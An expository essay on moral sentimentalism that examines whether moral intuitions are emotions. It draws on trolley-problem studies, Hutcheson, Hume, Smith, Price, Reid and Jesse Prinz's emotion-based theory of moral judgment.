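# Moral intuitions as emotions: the sentimentalist accounts and the evidence for them

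## What it means to say that a moral intuition is an emotion

Moral sentimentalism is a family of views on which morality is based on emotion. Francis Hutcheson and David Hume gave it its classic form in eighteenth-century Britain, in opposition to rationalists, who based morality on reason or the understanding. Part of the dispute concerns moral intuitions, which are impressions, formed without inference, that something is right or wrong, good or bad. Sentimentalists hold that such an impression is an emotional response, or that an emotional response contributes to it. Rationalists hold that it is an intellectual state, much like the impression that nothing can be blue and yellow all over.

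Two imaginary cases have become the standard examples. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track, next to a large man. Pushing the man off will kill him, but his body will stop the trolley and save the five. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, put both cases to 70,000 visitors to a website and asked what the bystander should do. On average across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case, and the footbridge figure was lower in every country. The visitors had selected themselves, and roughly a third were young, college-educated men, so the percentages are a poor guide to whole populations,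 but sampling is a less likely explanation for the gap between the cases.

The same number of people die in both cases, and the same number are saved. Yet many people who imagine the push have a reaction they would express as "that is wrong". What kind of mental state is that reaction?

### Intuition, judgment and guess

A considered moral judgment is a verdict that a person accepts on reflection, and an intuition can persist even when it conflicts with that judgment. A utilitarian believes that one should always do whatever brings about the most good, so she judges that the bystander should push the man. Yet pushing may still seem wrong to her when she imagines her own hands on his back. In *Moral Intuition*, Bedke describes a doctor who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Someone might become convinced that saving the greater number is always permissible, and so disbelieve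 the intuition that killing the patient is wrong, but still have that intuition. In *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition*, Antti Kauppinen says he is fairly convinced by the arguments against giving money to street beggars, yet when he faces a weather-worn man in the rain, it sometimes seems to him that he ought to give this time.

Kauppinen, following the philosopher Ole Koksvik, argues that a person can have an intuition while believing the opposite without contradicting themselves, which would not be possible if intuitions were beliefs. Optical illusions are similar. Two squares on a drawn checkerboard still look like different greys after the viewer has confirmed that they match. Nobody thinks the viewer is irrational for this, as they would be if they believed both that the squares match and that they do not.

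A quick guess also differs from an intuition because a person can guess without any answer seeming true to her. In psychology the word "intuition" usually covers any judgment that arrives without conscious reasoning. Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist whose work revived interest in sentimentalism, defines a moral intuition as a moral judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad attached. Kauppinen (2012), in *Moral Intuition in Philosophy and Psychology*, objects that this includes the products of habit and fast inference. In the philosophers' sense, speed does not distinguish an intuition from a guess, since an intuition may come only after long thought about a case. It is immediate in the sense that the person does not derive it from another belief.

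This makes intuitions hard to study with a questionnaire. A person who ticks "do not push" may have been struck by the wrongness of pushing, applied a rule she learned at school, or guessed. Awad and colleagues counted verdicts, as most experiments on moral thinking do.

Philosophers have given three main accounts of what the reaction is. The first is that it is a belief, which a person forms simply by understanding the case. The second is that it is an intellectual seeming, a non-emotional state in which a proposition strikes a person as true when they think about it. Bedke writes in *Intuitionism in Ethics* that virtually everyone who treats intuitions as seemings calls them intellectual. The third account, the sentimentalist one, is that the reaction is an emotion, such as horror or indignation at the push, and that for the push to seem wrong to someone just is for them to have that emotion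 towards it.

The utilitarian who believes the push is right but still finds it wrong is a problem for the first answer, that an intuition is a belief, though some of its defenders say instead that an intuition is only an attraction towards believing. Her case does not help to choose between an intellectual seeming and an emotion, because emotions can also persist despite contrary beliefs. Kurth (2022), in *Emotion*, describes visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass platform 4,000 feet above the canyon floor, who are terrified of stepping onto it even though they know it is safe.

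### The parts of an emotion

Suppose that Anna learns that a man in her weekly card game has been marking the deck and taking his friends' money. She is indignant. Her indignation feels hot, agitated and unpleasant. Her heart speeds up and adrenalin surges through her body. She has made an appraisal, which is an evaluation of how the situation bears on things she cares about. In this case, the appraisal is that someone has deceived and robbed people who trusted him. She need not have put this into words or even be conscious of it. She also has an urge to confront the man or expose him. What she does depends on the circumstances; if he is also her employer, she may say nothing.

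Her indignation is also about something: its target is the man, and its formal object is the evaluative feature it presents him as having. Fear presents its target as dangerous, sadness presents something as a loss, and indignation presents its target as having done something like an injustice. An emotion can be correct or mistaken because it presents its target as having such a feature. If another player marked the cards, Anna's indignation does not fit this man, even if it was natural for her to feel it.

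Anger that isn't a moral intuition has most of the same parts. Kauppinen thinks anger is moral because the angry person expects everyone to share it. He resents drivers who dawdle below the speed limit in good weather, but he doesn't expect anyone else to share his resentment. He does expect everyone to share his anger when a driver cuts in front of him.

Philosophers have long disputed which of these parts are essential to an emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) sorts the theories into those that put feeling first, those that put evaluation first and those that put motivation first. The dispute matters here because a sentimentalist has to say which part of Anna's indignation presents the cheating as unjust. If an appraisal does this without the feeling, a rationalist can agree that emotions and intuitions go together but say that the emotion contains the intuition,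 which is itself intellectual. Kauppinen answers that the feeling does the presenting. On his view, the feeling of grief presents the death as a loss, and a person who merely registered the loss would be like a colour-blind person who believes that something is red. This answer commits him to a particular theory of emotion, without which the rationalist's description would be just as good as his own.

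### Four sentimentalist claims

Writers often use "sentimentalism" for several different claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) distinguishes them by the question each one answers, and the card game can illustrate these questions.

| Claim | Question it answers | Sentimentalist answer | A rival answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Why does Anna judge that the man did wrong? | Her emotions led her to | She reasoned her way there, or saw it by intellectual intuition |
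| Constitutive | What does her judgment consist in? | An emotion, or a disposition to have one | An ordinary belief |
| Metaphysical | What makes the cheating wrong? | The emotions that it causes or merits | Something independent of anyone's responses |
| Epistemic | What justifies her in thinking it wrong? | Her emotion, without further inference | Reasoning or intellectual insight |

A thoroughgoing sentimentalist accepts all four answers. Nothing in logic forces the package on anyone, as examples show.

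The psychologist Joshua Greene argues that emotion causes people's refusal to push the man off the footbridge, and concludes that the refusal deserves less trust. Someone could accept Greene's causal claim and still hold that the refusal expresses an ordinary belief rather than an emotion, and that the facts about killing don't depend on what anyone feels.

A. J. Ayer's emotivism includes only the constitutive claim, that a moral thought consists in a feeling. Ayer did not believe in moral facts, so on his view emotions could not ground them or give knowledge of them. An argument, rather than an earlier emotion, could have caused the feeling.

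The metaphysical claim is that wrongness consists in meriting disapproval, as being funny perhaps consists in meriting amusement. A person with no sense of humour can still believe that *The Simpsons* is funny because other people have told her so. If the metaphysical claim is true, a person who feels nothing about cheating can likewise believe that it is wrong because others have told her so. Her belief is about emotions, but it is not itself an emotion and does not result from one of her own. She might even hold that most people learn their morals from parents and books, and that people's feelings are too partial to count as evidence.

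Someone can accept the epistemic claim by itself, using danger as a model. A hiker's fear may give her some reason to think a path is dangerous, although the danger is the risk of a fall and would exist even if nobody were afraid. Someone who thinks indignation is related to injustice in the same way can still hold that moral judgments are ordinary beliefs and that most of them come from upbringing. The philosopher Sabine Roeser holds a similar view. According to Bedke, she thinks that moral emotions give access to objective moral truths, though she also thinks that these emotions partly consist of judgments.

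The claim that a moral intuition is an emotion differs from all four claims. The constitutive claim comes nearest, but it is about judgments, and the utilitarian at the footbridge has an intuition that goes against her judgment. A philosopher can therefore hold that intuitions are emotions and judgments are ordinary beliefs. Kauppinen holds this view, and allows that psychopaths may make genuine moral judgments even though wrongness never strikes them as it strikes other people. So evidence that people with little emotion can make moral judgments counts against the constitutive claim, but the claim about intuitions could still be true.

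### Cause, accompaniment and constitution

Suppose that people who find the push wrong also feel horror at it. The horror could be related to the intuition in three ways. First, it could be a separate, earlier state that causes the intuition. Second, it could merely accompany the intuition, either because the intuition produces it or because something else, such as an unconscious analysis of the case, produces both. Richard Price, an eighteenth-century rationalist, held that moral feelings accompany our perception of right and wrong as its consequences. Third, the horror could constitute the intuition, as a lump of clay constitutes a statue. On this view there is only one state, and being horrified at the push in the right way is what it is for the push to seem wrong.

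Much of the evidence cited for sentimentalism does not distinguish among these relations. Greene and his colleagues found activity in emotion-related areas of the brain when people decided against pushing. This is a correlation, and Kauppinen (2012) points out in *Sentimentalism* that such imaging leaves open whether the emotion causes the judgment, follows from it or constitutes it.

Experiments that change an emotion and then look for a change in the verdict give better evidence, because if the verdict changes, the emotion was not just a by-product. Kauppinen (2022), in *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?*, distinguishes integral emotions, which are about the thing judged, from incidental ones, which are not. Disgust at a foul smell in the laboratory is incidental. If it made people judge the push in the footbridge case more harshly, that would be evidence that emotion influences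 the intuition, but not that emotion constitutes it, because an emotion that constitutes the intuition has to be about the push.

Cases in which one state occurs without the other are more direct evidence about constitution. A clear case of someone to whom the push seems wrong but who feels nothing about it would refute both the claim that all moral intuitions are emotions and the claim that an emotion must always cause them. It would not refute a weaker thesis, which Kauppinen is willing to accept instead, that emotions constitute some moral intuitions and intellectual seemings constitute others. But a clear case is hard to recognise. Kauppinen says that after reading the footbridge case 468 times he may no longer feel even a calm passion, Hume's term for an emotion with little felt disturbance. He concludes that he has then lost the intuition and kept only an attraction to believe that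 the push is wrong. A rationalist will say that he still has the intuition. Without a way to tell that an intuition is present that assumes neither theory, each side can describe the case to fit its own view, and questionnaire answers will not settle the disagreement.

In *Moral Experience*, James Hutton uses imagined examples to argue that emotion and intuition come and go together. In one, a man who has come to accept the utilitarian case for slavery in rare circumstances watches the television drama *Roots* and finds that he can no longer accept it. Hutton argues that this change of outlook would be hard to believe if the man felt no emotion, but just as believable if he read the novel instead and felt the same emotions. He concedes that his opponents, who think that moral experience is a kind of perception, could explain this pattern by supposing that the emotion causes a separate perception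 of wrongness. He prefers the view that the emotion constitutes the moral experience, because it is simpler and because an emotion already presents its object as good or bad, which makes a separate perception unnecessary.

The choice between saying that emotions constitute moral intuitions and saying that they reliably cause them rests on an argument from economy, which is only as strong as its premise that emotions by themselves present their objects as wrong. In principle, an experiment could settle the choice. Suppose an intervention left every part of a person's horror at the push intact, including its feeling, appraisal and target, but the push no longer seemed wrong to her. Her horror would then have been at most a cause of the intuition. It is hard to see how an experimenter could establish that this had happened, since the main evidence of how things seem to people is what they report.

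## Hutcheson and Hume: the moral sense and the role of sentiment

Francis Hutcheson, an Irish-born philosopher who taught at Glasgow, published his *Inquiry* in 1725. Hume published the volume on morals of his *Treatise of Human Nature* in 1740. In the *Inquiry*, Hutcheson argued mainly against Thomas Hobbes and Bernard Mandeville, who traced morality to self-interest, while Hume argued mainly against the rationalists. An argument that works against one of these positions may not work against the other.

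### Approval without advantage

Hutcheson, in *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue*, imagines two men who benefit us equally. One acts out of love for us, the other out of self-interest or because someone forces him. We feel quite differently about them. If approval were only a sense of advantage, we would feel the same about both, and we would regard a generous friend much as we do a fertile field.

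In another of Hutcheson's examples, persecuted artisans flee to Britain and start industries that enrich almost everyone there. In a neighbouring country, brave burgomasters fight a long war against a tyrant and found a republic that competes with British trade. The artisans have done Britain far more good, but he is confident his readers will admire the burgomasters more. He adds that a bribe may persuade a man to wrong an orphan but cannot make him approve of doing so, just as a doctor's advice cannot make a foul medicine taste pleasant.

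Hutcheson concludes that we perceive moral good as something other than advantage, and he calls our ability to perceive it a moral sense. By a "sense" he means only that the mind receives certain ideas from an object whether or not we want it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson* explains that he counts the moral sense among several internal senses, which respond only after the mind has assembled or compared other ideas, as when someone with a good ear enjoys the harmony among notes. So the moral sense, like a moral intuition, may respond only after long thought, but its response is not a conclusion drawn from that thought.

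These examples make a strong case against the self-interest theory, but a rationalist can accept them all. She also thinks that we admire the burgomasters for something besides their usefulness to us, and she adds that reason discovers what it is. Hutcheson answered the rationalists in a later work, *Illustrations on the Moral Sense*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued there that a true statement about an action can justify it only to someone who already approves of the action's end. "It tends to preserve our countrymen" justifies risking one's life in a war if preserving them is good. It is also true that cruel actions are well suited to causing misery, but that doesn't justify them. If the rationalist replies that reason shows some ends to be good in themselves, Hutcheson says that she is using "reasonable" as another word for what the moral sense approves.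 This is more an accusation than a proof, because the rationalist believes that reason itself can recognize good ends.

John Balguy, one of these rationalists, objected in 1728 that Hutcheson made virtue arbitrary, since God could have given us opposite instincts. Hutcheson replied that a benevolent God would never have made us approve of cruelty. This assumes that benevolence is better than cruelty, which creatures with the opposite instincts would deny. But Balguy's objection has force only if the moral sense makes actions good, and scholars disagree about whether Hutcheson thought so. In one book he writes that things get the name of good by causing pleasant perceptions, and in another that virtue pleases us because it is already excellent. The encyclopedia entry suggests that these statements are compatible if pleasure determines which property we call goodness, but the property would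 exist without the pleasure. Hutcheson would then accept the epistemic claim of sentimentalism and reject the metaphysical one.

### Benevolence times ability

In the early editions of the *Inquiry*, Hutcheson tried to put the workings of the moral sense into a formula:

M = B × A

Hutcheson treats the amount of public good a person produces (M) as her benevolence (B) multiplied by her ability (A), so B = M/A. He identifies benevolence with virtue. Nobody can do more good than she is able to, so someone who does all the good in her power has a benevolence of 1, the highest possible score.

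Hutcheson adjusts the calculation for self-interest. If a person acts partly for her own gain, he subtracts the part of the good that her self-interest accounts for, which he calls I, so that B = (M − I)/A. If she acts against her own interest, he adds the advantage she gave up, so that B = (M + I)/A. The units below are invented.

| Person | Ability | Good done | Interest | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
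| Rich merchant, no gain expected | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20/100 = 0.2 |
| Poor neighbour, no gain expected | 10 | 8 | 0 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| Rich merchant, partly after profit | 100 | 20 | 10 in favour | (20 − 10)/100 = 0.1 |
| Poor neighbour, at a cost to herself | 10 | 8 | 1 against | (8 + 1)/10 = 0.9 |

The merchant does more than twice as much good as the neighbour, but the neighbour has four times the merchant's benevolence, even when helping requires no sacrifice from her. The moral sense therefore responds to a motive, and the good done is evidence of how strong the motive was. Hutcheson uses this as a further argument against the self-interest theory. We admire a small kindness far more when we learn that it was all the person could do, but nobody likes a barren farm better on hearing that it yields as much as it can.

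Nobody can measure these quantities, and Hutcheson removed the equations from the final edition. The formula also gives odd results for wrongdoing, where he replaces benevolence with hatred. In notes to his modernised version of the text, Hutcheson's *The origin of our ideas of virtue or moral good* (2011), Jonathan Bennett points out that a murderer who hated his victim would count as less wicked if he also stood to inherit her money.

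A more serious difficulty is that many moral intuitions do not seem to be about benevolence. In the two trolley cases, a bystander who pushes the man to save five people may be as benevolent as one who turns the switch, and equally able to help, so the formula gives both the same score. Yet many people find only the push wrong. Hutcheson could say that a practice of pushing people off bridges would do harm in the long run, since he defends some general prohibitions this way. That might justify the intuition, but someone horrified by the push is probably not responding to such a calculation.

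### Hume's argument from motivation

Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the section that opens his volume on morals, argues directly against the rationalists:

1. Morals excite passions, and they produce or prevent actions.
2. Reason alone can never do this.
3. Therefore morals do not come from reason alone.

Hume's evidence that morals move us is common experience: people do things because they think them a duty, and avoid others because they think them unjust. His argument that reason alone cannot move us comes mostly from an earlier section of the *Treatise*, *Of the influencing motives of the will*. There he says that reason can work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discover causes and effects. A merchant adds up his account with someone because he wants to settle a debt, and without some such want the total would have no influence on him. Discovering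 that one thing causes another does not move a person who is indifferent to both. On this view, we can use reason to learn how to get what we want, or that something we would want exists, but only a passion moves us to act.

Hume's second argument is that reason is concerned with truth and falsehood, while passions cannot be true or false because they represent nothing. When he is angry, he writes, his anger no more refers to anything beyond itself than being "thirsty, or sick, or more than five foot high" does. This is hard to combine with the view that a moral intuition is an emotion. If Anna is indignant at the wrong player, Hume can say only that her indignation rests on a false belief. If emotions represent nothing, they cannot present the cheating as unjust, so a sentimentalist who says they do must give up this part of Hume's case.

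The argument is valid, but rationalists have denied each of its premises. Some hold that recognizing a duty to keep a promise can move a person without any prior desire. Others say that moral beliefs move only people who also care about doing right. The experience Hume appeals to fits both replies, since someone deterred by the thought of injustice may simply care about justice.

Hume's argument concerns morals in general, but it may work better for intuitions than for considered judgments. In the footbridge case, a utilitarian may judge that she ought to push the man and still recoil from doing it. An emotion would explain why she recoils, while her judgment cannot. But a rationalist can reply that pushing him first seems wrong to her intellectually, and that this impression causes her aversion.

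Hume also challenges the rationalists to find the wrongness that reason is supposed to discover. He argues that a sapling that grows up and kills its parent oak stands in the same relation to it as a child who murders a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. Rationalists can reply that the child chose to kill. Hume answers that the choice only causes the killing and leaves the relation unchanged. But a rationalist has no reason to leave out of the relation that the child knowingly betrays someone to whom it owes its life, which a tree cannot do.

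His other example is wilful murder. He writes that if you examine it from every side, you find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but "the vice entirely escapes you, as long as you consider the object". You find the vice only when you notice a feeling of disapproval in yourself. He compares vice to colours and sounds, which the science of his day located in the mind rather than in objects.

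### Moral distinctions as felt

Hume reaches his positive view by elimination. He divides the contents of the mind into impressions, which include sensations and emotions, and ideas, the fainter copies of impressions that we use in thinking. If we cannot tell virtue from vice by comparing ideas, we must do so through an impression. He concludes that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of". The impression is pleasant when we contemplate virtue and unpleasant when we contemplate vice.

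Hume denies that we notice the pleasure and then infer that the character is virtuous. He says that in feeling this particular kind of pleasure we "in effect feel that it is virtuous", and that the feeling constitutes our praise. So he holds that emotion constitutes approval and doesn't merely cause it.

Hume argues that "pleasure" covers very different sensations, and that the pleasures of wine and music differ from each other as well as from moral pleasure. This is why we do not call wine or music virtuous, though both please us. Moral pleasure arises only when we consider a character in general, apart from our own interest. We can therefore esteem an enemy whose good qualities harm us, though Hume admits that people rarely separate this esteem from feelings based on their own interest.

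### Sympathy and the common point of view

Hume uses sympathy to explain why a stranger's character pleases or displeases us. He uses the word for a process that passes feelings from one person to another, not for pity. *Of the love of fame* describes how it works. Suppose that a colleague of Anna's hears her talk about the card game. The colleague forms an idea of her distress from her face and voice. He is always vividly aware of himself, and some of this vividness passes to his ideas of people who are connected with him, whether because they resemble him, live near him or belong to his family. His idea of Anna's distress becomes so lively that it turns into distress of his own. The thought of the cheat's dishonesty, which caused the distress, is then unpleasant to him, and this unpleasant feeling is his disapproval.

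Seeing the cause of an emotion is enough to make us share it, even without seeing signs of it in anyone. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume says that watching a surgeon's assistants lay out bandages and heat the irons would fill him with pity and terror before the operation had begun. This is how we can approve of a generous character just by considering what such a character tends to do for people.

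Sympathy favours people who are close to us. The colleague would feel less if the victim were a foreigner, and the cheat's brother may feel mostly for the cheat. Hume considers the objection that approval cannot come from sympathy, because sympathy is weaker for people far away, yet we approve equally of the same qualities in China and in England. He replies that we correct for distance. A master may feel more warmly towards his diligent servant than towards Marcus Brutus, whom he has only read about, but he does not call the servant the better man, because he knows he would admire Brutus much more if he were as close to him as he is to the servant.

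People make this correction because they could not otherwise talk to one another. Anna, her colleague and the cheat's brother each start from a different position, and their positions change as strangers become friends. If each spoke only from their own position, they would continually contradict one another. So they settle on a common point of view, from which they consider how the man's character affects him and the people who deal with him, and leave out what he has done to or for themselves. The brother can then agree that the man is dishonest, because anyone who sympathises with the other players will find his character unpleasant. Some recent sentimentalists use the same standpoint to answer the worry that emotions are too biased to trust.

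Hume describes the standpoint as a way of correcting sympathy, but sympathy still supplies the feeling. The people around a man may be strangers to us, and what we feel on their behalf is often faint. Hume allows for faint emotions in *Division of the Subject*, where he sorts emotions into violent ones, such as love, hatred and grief, and calm ones, including the sense of beauty and ugliness in actions. Calm passions can still govern what we do. Hume writes that we know them more by their effects than by how they feel, so people mistake them for reason.

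This lets a sentimentalist answer anyone who says that pushing the man seems wrong to her although she feels nothing, by suggesting that she may be mistaking a calm passion for a thought. It also makes the theory harder to test. If a passion can be imperceptible, introspection cannot show that it is absent, and it may affect conduct in the same way as a belief combined with a wish to do right.

### Is the corrected verdict a feeling or a belief?

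Hume's text supports two readings. On the first, taking the common point of view changes what a person feels, and the corrected verdict is the feeling she then has. Hume ends his summary of the theory by saying that the pleasures and interests we consider from this point of view "alone produce that particular feeling or sentiment, on which moral distinctions depend". This fits his earlier statement that moral distinctions are felt, and the feeling could be a calm passion.

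On the other reading, the corrected verdict is a belief about what one would feel in a different position. Hume says that we blame a bad action in history as much as one in our neighbourhood last week, meaning that we know from reflection that the historical action would arouse equally strong disapproval if it were equally near. He also says that we learn from experience to correct our sentiments, "or at least" our language where the sentiments will not change. In *Of goodness and benevolence*, he compares the correction to judging size. A distant house looks small, but we do not conclude that it has shrunk. He adds that the heart does not always follow the general standard, which is still good enough for conversation, the pulpit and the schools. UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise* take this passage to mean that the heart does not generate the conclusions we draw, which favours the belief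 reading.

The belief reading is a problem for the argument from motivation. A belief about what I would feel if I had lived near Brutus is a belief about causes and effects, and reason produces such beliefs. By Hume's own premise it could not move me, so either corrected verdicts do not move people by themselves or reason can do more than he allows. The feeling reading avoids this problem, but then we need to explain why our verdicts stay the same when our feelings vary. Perhaps Hume thought that reflection sometimes changes the feeling and sometimes changes only what we say, as his phrase about correcting our language "at least" suggests.

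Just as the house still looks small after we have judged it to be large, the servant may still seem the better man to his master after the master has corrected his verdict. That impression corresponds to an intuition, and it is plainly a feeling on either reading. So even if the corrected verdict is a belief, Hume's account leaves room for the view that moral intuitions are emotions.

### Smith, Price and Reid

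Adam Smith accepted that morality depends on sentiment but rejected the moral sense. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he asked what power of the mind makes some characters agreeable to us and others disagreeable. Hutcheson had answered that it is a single special power that produces a unique feeling. Smith objected that approval does not feel the same from case to case. Anger at a man and anger at a child differ in detail but are recognisably the same emotion. By contrast, we feel softened when we approve of a tender act and elevated when we approve of a heroic one, and Smith could find no common feature that would mark these feelings as products of one sense.

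Smith traced moral approval to four sources instead. We sympathise with the motives of the person who acts, and with the gratitude of those who benefit. We notice that the conduct agrees with general rules, and we find it beautiful as part of a system that promotes happiness. He asked what was left to attribute to a moral sense once these were taken away. He also noted that we judge people's moral responses, although nobody calls a person's eyesight black or white. We would be disgusted by a spectator who applauded a tyrant's cruelty, and would call his moral sense depraved.

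Smith's point about variety damages Hutcheson's theory, which requires a single sense with one kind of object. It does less harm to the claim that moral intuitions are emotions, since horror, indignation and contempt could each present a different sort of wrong. It also means that an experiment on one emotion, such as disgust, tells us little about the others.

Richard Price and Thomas Reid objected to the view, shared by Hutcheson, Hume and Smith, that moral distinctions come from feeling. In his *Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758), Price argued that the understanding can supply new ideas, including those of right and wrong, as well as compare ideas it gets from elsewhere. If so, Hume's argument by elimination fails. Price thought that feelings follow our perceptions of virtue and vice but are not part of them, and that these feelings are useful because human reason is slow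 and weak. Similarly, Pythagoras was supposedly so delighted with a theorem that he sacrificed oxen, but his delight was distinct from the theorem's truth.

Reid, Smith's successor at Glasgow, argued in his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788) that moral approval contains a judgment, and that the accompanying feeling and esteem depend on that judgment. He compared saying that a man acted well with saying that the man's conduct gave the speaker an agreeable feeling. Someone can deny that the man acted well without insulting the speaker, but denying that the speaker had the feeling amounts to calling him a liar, so the two remarks mean different things. This is a good objection to Hume's statement that when you call an action vicious you mean only that you have a feeling of blame. It does not count against the view that the speaker's words express his disapproval without reporting it,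 and it does not settle what happens before he speaks, when the action first strikes him as wrong. Reid thought that a judgment comes first and brings the feeling with it, but Hume could reply that the judgment puts into words what the speaker already felt.

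## Prinz: moral concepts built from emotional dispositions

People often call an act wrong without noticing any feeling. In *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), the American philosopher Jesse Prinz bases moral judgments on lasting dispositions to have emotions, which a person keeps even while calm or asleep. He regards his work as an extension of Hume's.

### Sentiments and emotions

In *A construção emocional da moral*, the Portuguese edition of the book, Prinz calls such a disposition a sentiment. Someone who loves tiramisu is happy to find it on the menu and miserable when the restaurant runs out. The happiness and misery are passing emotions, and the love of tiramisu is the sentiment that gives rise to both. Someone with a phobia of flying still has it at home, though she may feel afraid only when she boards a plane. Prinz compares a sentiment to something stored in long-term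 memory, a real state of the person that stays inactive until something triggers it.

On Prinz's theory, to think an act wrong is to have a sentiment of disapprobation towards it, which is a disposition to feel anger, contempt or disgust when others do it and guilt or shame when one does it oneself. Prinz explains in *Morality is a Culturally Conditioned Response* why the disposition must include both the emotions about others and those about oneself. Eating cow's tongue disgusts many people, but only a moral vegetarian would be ashamed of having eaten it.

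Prinz also explains what wrongness is, starting from a comparison with colour: a banana is yellow because it causes a certain experience in normal observers, and an act is wrong because it causes disapprobation in them. But people disapprove of different things, so he has to say whose disapprobation counts. According to Ramirez (2013), in *Critical review*, Prinz holds that the judgment that an act is wrong is true if and only if the act is the object of a sentiment of disapprobation in the relevant person or people, usually the speaker. Prinz therefore accepts both the constitutive and the metaphysical claims of sentimentalism.

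### Which emotion goes with which offence

Prinz agrees with Smith that disapproval is not a single feeling. He builds on an experiment in which the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues described misdeeds to Japanese and American participants and asked which emotion fitted each. Participants tended to choose anger for harm to a person, such as murder, and contempt for disrespect, such as a teenager starting dinner before the others had their food. They tended to choose disgust for acts that people tend to regard as polluting the body.

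Prinz makes two changes to this scheme. Rozin's group linked disgust to religious purity, but Prinz links it to whatever people perceive as unnatural, since secular people also feel disgust at some sexual acts and at mutilation. He also suggests that contempt is a blend of anger and disgust, because an offence against a community harms people and upsets what its members see as a natural order. He then adds the emotions people have about their own offences and those of people they love.

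| Offence | By a stranger | By oneself | By a loved one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against persons | Anger | Guilt | Hurt |
| Against the community | Contempt | Guilt and shame | Hurt and shame |
| Against the perceived natural order | Disgust | Shame | Shame |

Prinz tested the column for one's own offences by asking people to imagine committing offences and to choose between guilt and shame. They overwhelmingly chose guilt for taking something and never returning it, and mostly chose shame for letting a very old person kiss them romantically. They chose neither emotion significantly more often for starting a family dinner before everyone had sat down. These results fit the table, but people who must choose between two words may pick the better one without being disposed to feel either emotion.

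Not all anger is moral. In an example Prinz takes from the philosopher Kurt Baier, parents spend their son's college savings on an extravagant holiday. The son is angry but says that they had no obligation to pay for his education. Prinz replies that this is ordinary anger, and that moral anger is a response to injustice or to a violation of rights. This reply risks being circular. If the son needs the concept of injustice before he can feel moral anger, he cannot get the concept from that anger. Prinz's requirement of self-directed emotions provides a better answer, because the son could be angry with his parents without being disposed to feel guilty if he spent his own savings in the same way. But guilt must then be definable without moral concepts, so Prinz tries to describe it as a kind of sadness that people learn to feel about harming those they care about.

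### A calm remark about theft

Suppose that a year after the card game, Anna is helping to write the rules of a sports club. She remarks that theft is wrong, in the same tone she might use to mention the opening hours. She isn't indignant with anyone.

On Prinz's account, her remark expresses a sentiment. She would be angry if another member emptied the till, guilty if she did it herself, and hurt if her son did. She has these dispositions even when she is calm, just as a person sitting at home can truthfully say she is afraid of flying.

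Hume would have to say that Anna feels a calm passion too faint to notice. Prinz's account doesn't require an unnoticed feeling, and it is easier to check because a disposition produces emotions in the right circumstances. If Anna never minded anyone's thefts, including her own, Prinz would conclude that she didn't think theft wrong and was only repeating what others say.

In later work, however, Prinz adds that when a value becomes active in thought, it produces an emotion, other things being equal, and that this emotion constitutes the judgment on that occasion. This makes Anna's remark harder to explain, because if she feels nothing, she has the value but may not be making a judgment of the usual kind. Prinz accepts that moral words used without emotion may express a different kind of thought. Yet Anna seems to mean the same thing by "theft is wrong" as she did when she was furious with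 the cheat. The version of the theory in which her words express the disposition explains this better.

A rationalist can agree that Anna would react in all these ways but say that she would do so because she believes theft is wrong. So Prinz needs a reason to think that the disposition is the moral attitude and not an effect of it.

### The marijuana study and other arguments

Prinz asked students in an introductory philosophy class about Fred, whose fraternity brothers sometimes smoke marijuana. Fred tells them that they are doing nothing wrong, but he feels disgusted when he sees them smoking. To prove that he thinks it is acceptable, he smokes some himself, and afterwards he is deeply ashamed. The students had to say whether it was more likely that Fred really thinks smoking is wrong, or that he feels bad about it but really thinks it is acceptable. Of the students, 68.4% chose the first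 answer.

Another twenty students read about Frank, who tells his fraternity brothers that smoking is wrong but feels no anger or disgust when they do it. One day, when they are not around, he smokes and feels no shame. Of these students, 89.5% said that Frank really thinks smoking is acceptable.

Prinz concludes that most people treat someone's feelings as evidence of that person's moral views, even when the person says otherwise. He admits that the students may simply distrust what people say about themselves, that evidence of an attitude is not the same as the attitude, and that popular beliefs about moral judgment may be false.

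The samples were also very small: 68.4% would be 13 answers out of 19, and coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. Frank also smokes in secret, so the students may have judged him by his conduct rather than his lack of feeling. The two answers about Fred left out a third possibility, that smoking seems wrong to him although he judges that it isn't, as with the utilitarian at the footbridge. So we can't tell from the study whether the students thought Fred's shame was his judgment or an intuition that conflicted with it.

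Prinz also argues from cases in which people keep a moral view after losing their reasons for it. He describes an experiment in which psychologists told American students about a brother and sister who have sex once, by mutual consent. They use contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Eighty percent of the students called this wrong. The experimenters rebutted each reason the students gave, pointing out, for example, that there could be no deformed children and that the community would never find out. The students tended to concede these points, but only 17% changed their verdict, and many of the others said that incest was just wrong or disgusting.

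Prinz thinks it unlikely that the students had good reasons they could not put into words, because people have little occasion to learn arguments against consensual incest, and such arguments are hard to find even after careful thought. He thinks the students were expressing a basic value, which supplies reasons for other judgments but is not itself based on further reasons. But the students may also have doubted the story, or they may have accepted that the couple came to no harm and still thought the couple took a serious risk, which would be a reason for calling what they did wrong.

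Prinz also appeals to the trolley cases. He thinks that people have an emotionally based rule against killing and a somewhat weaker one in favour of saving lives, and that they follow the rule that arouses the stronger emotion. On his account, people refuse to push a man to his death because the thought of it is so horrible. In a study by Greene and his colleagues, 31% approved of pushing the man, but 63% approved when the bystander could drop him through a trapdoor by pulling a lever. Prinz attributes the difference to the weaker emotion that the lever arouses. The results would also fit if people see a moral difference between using their own strength against someone and operating a switch, and feel more horror because of it.

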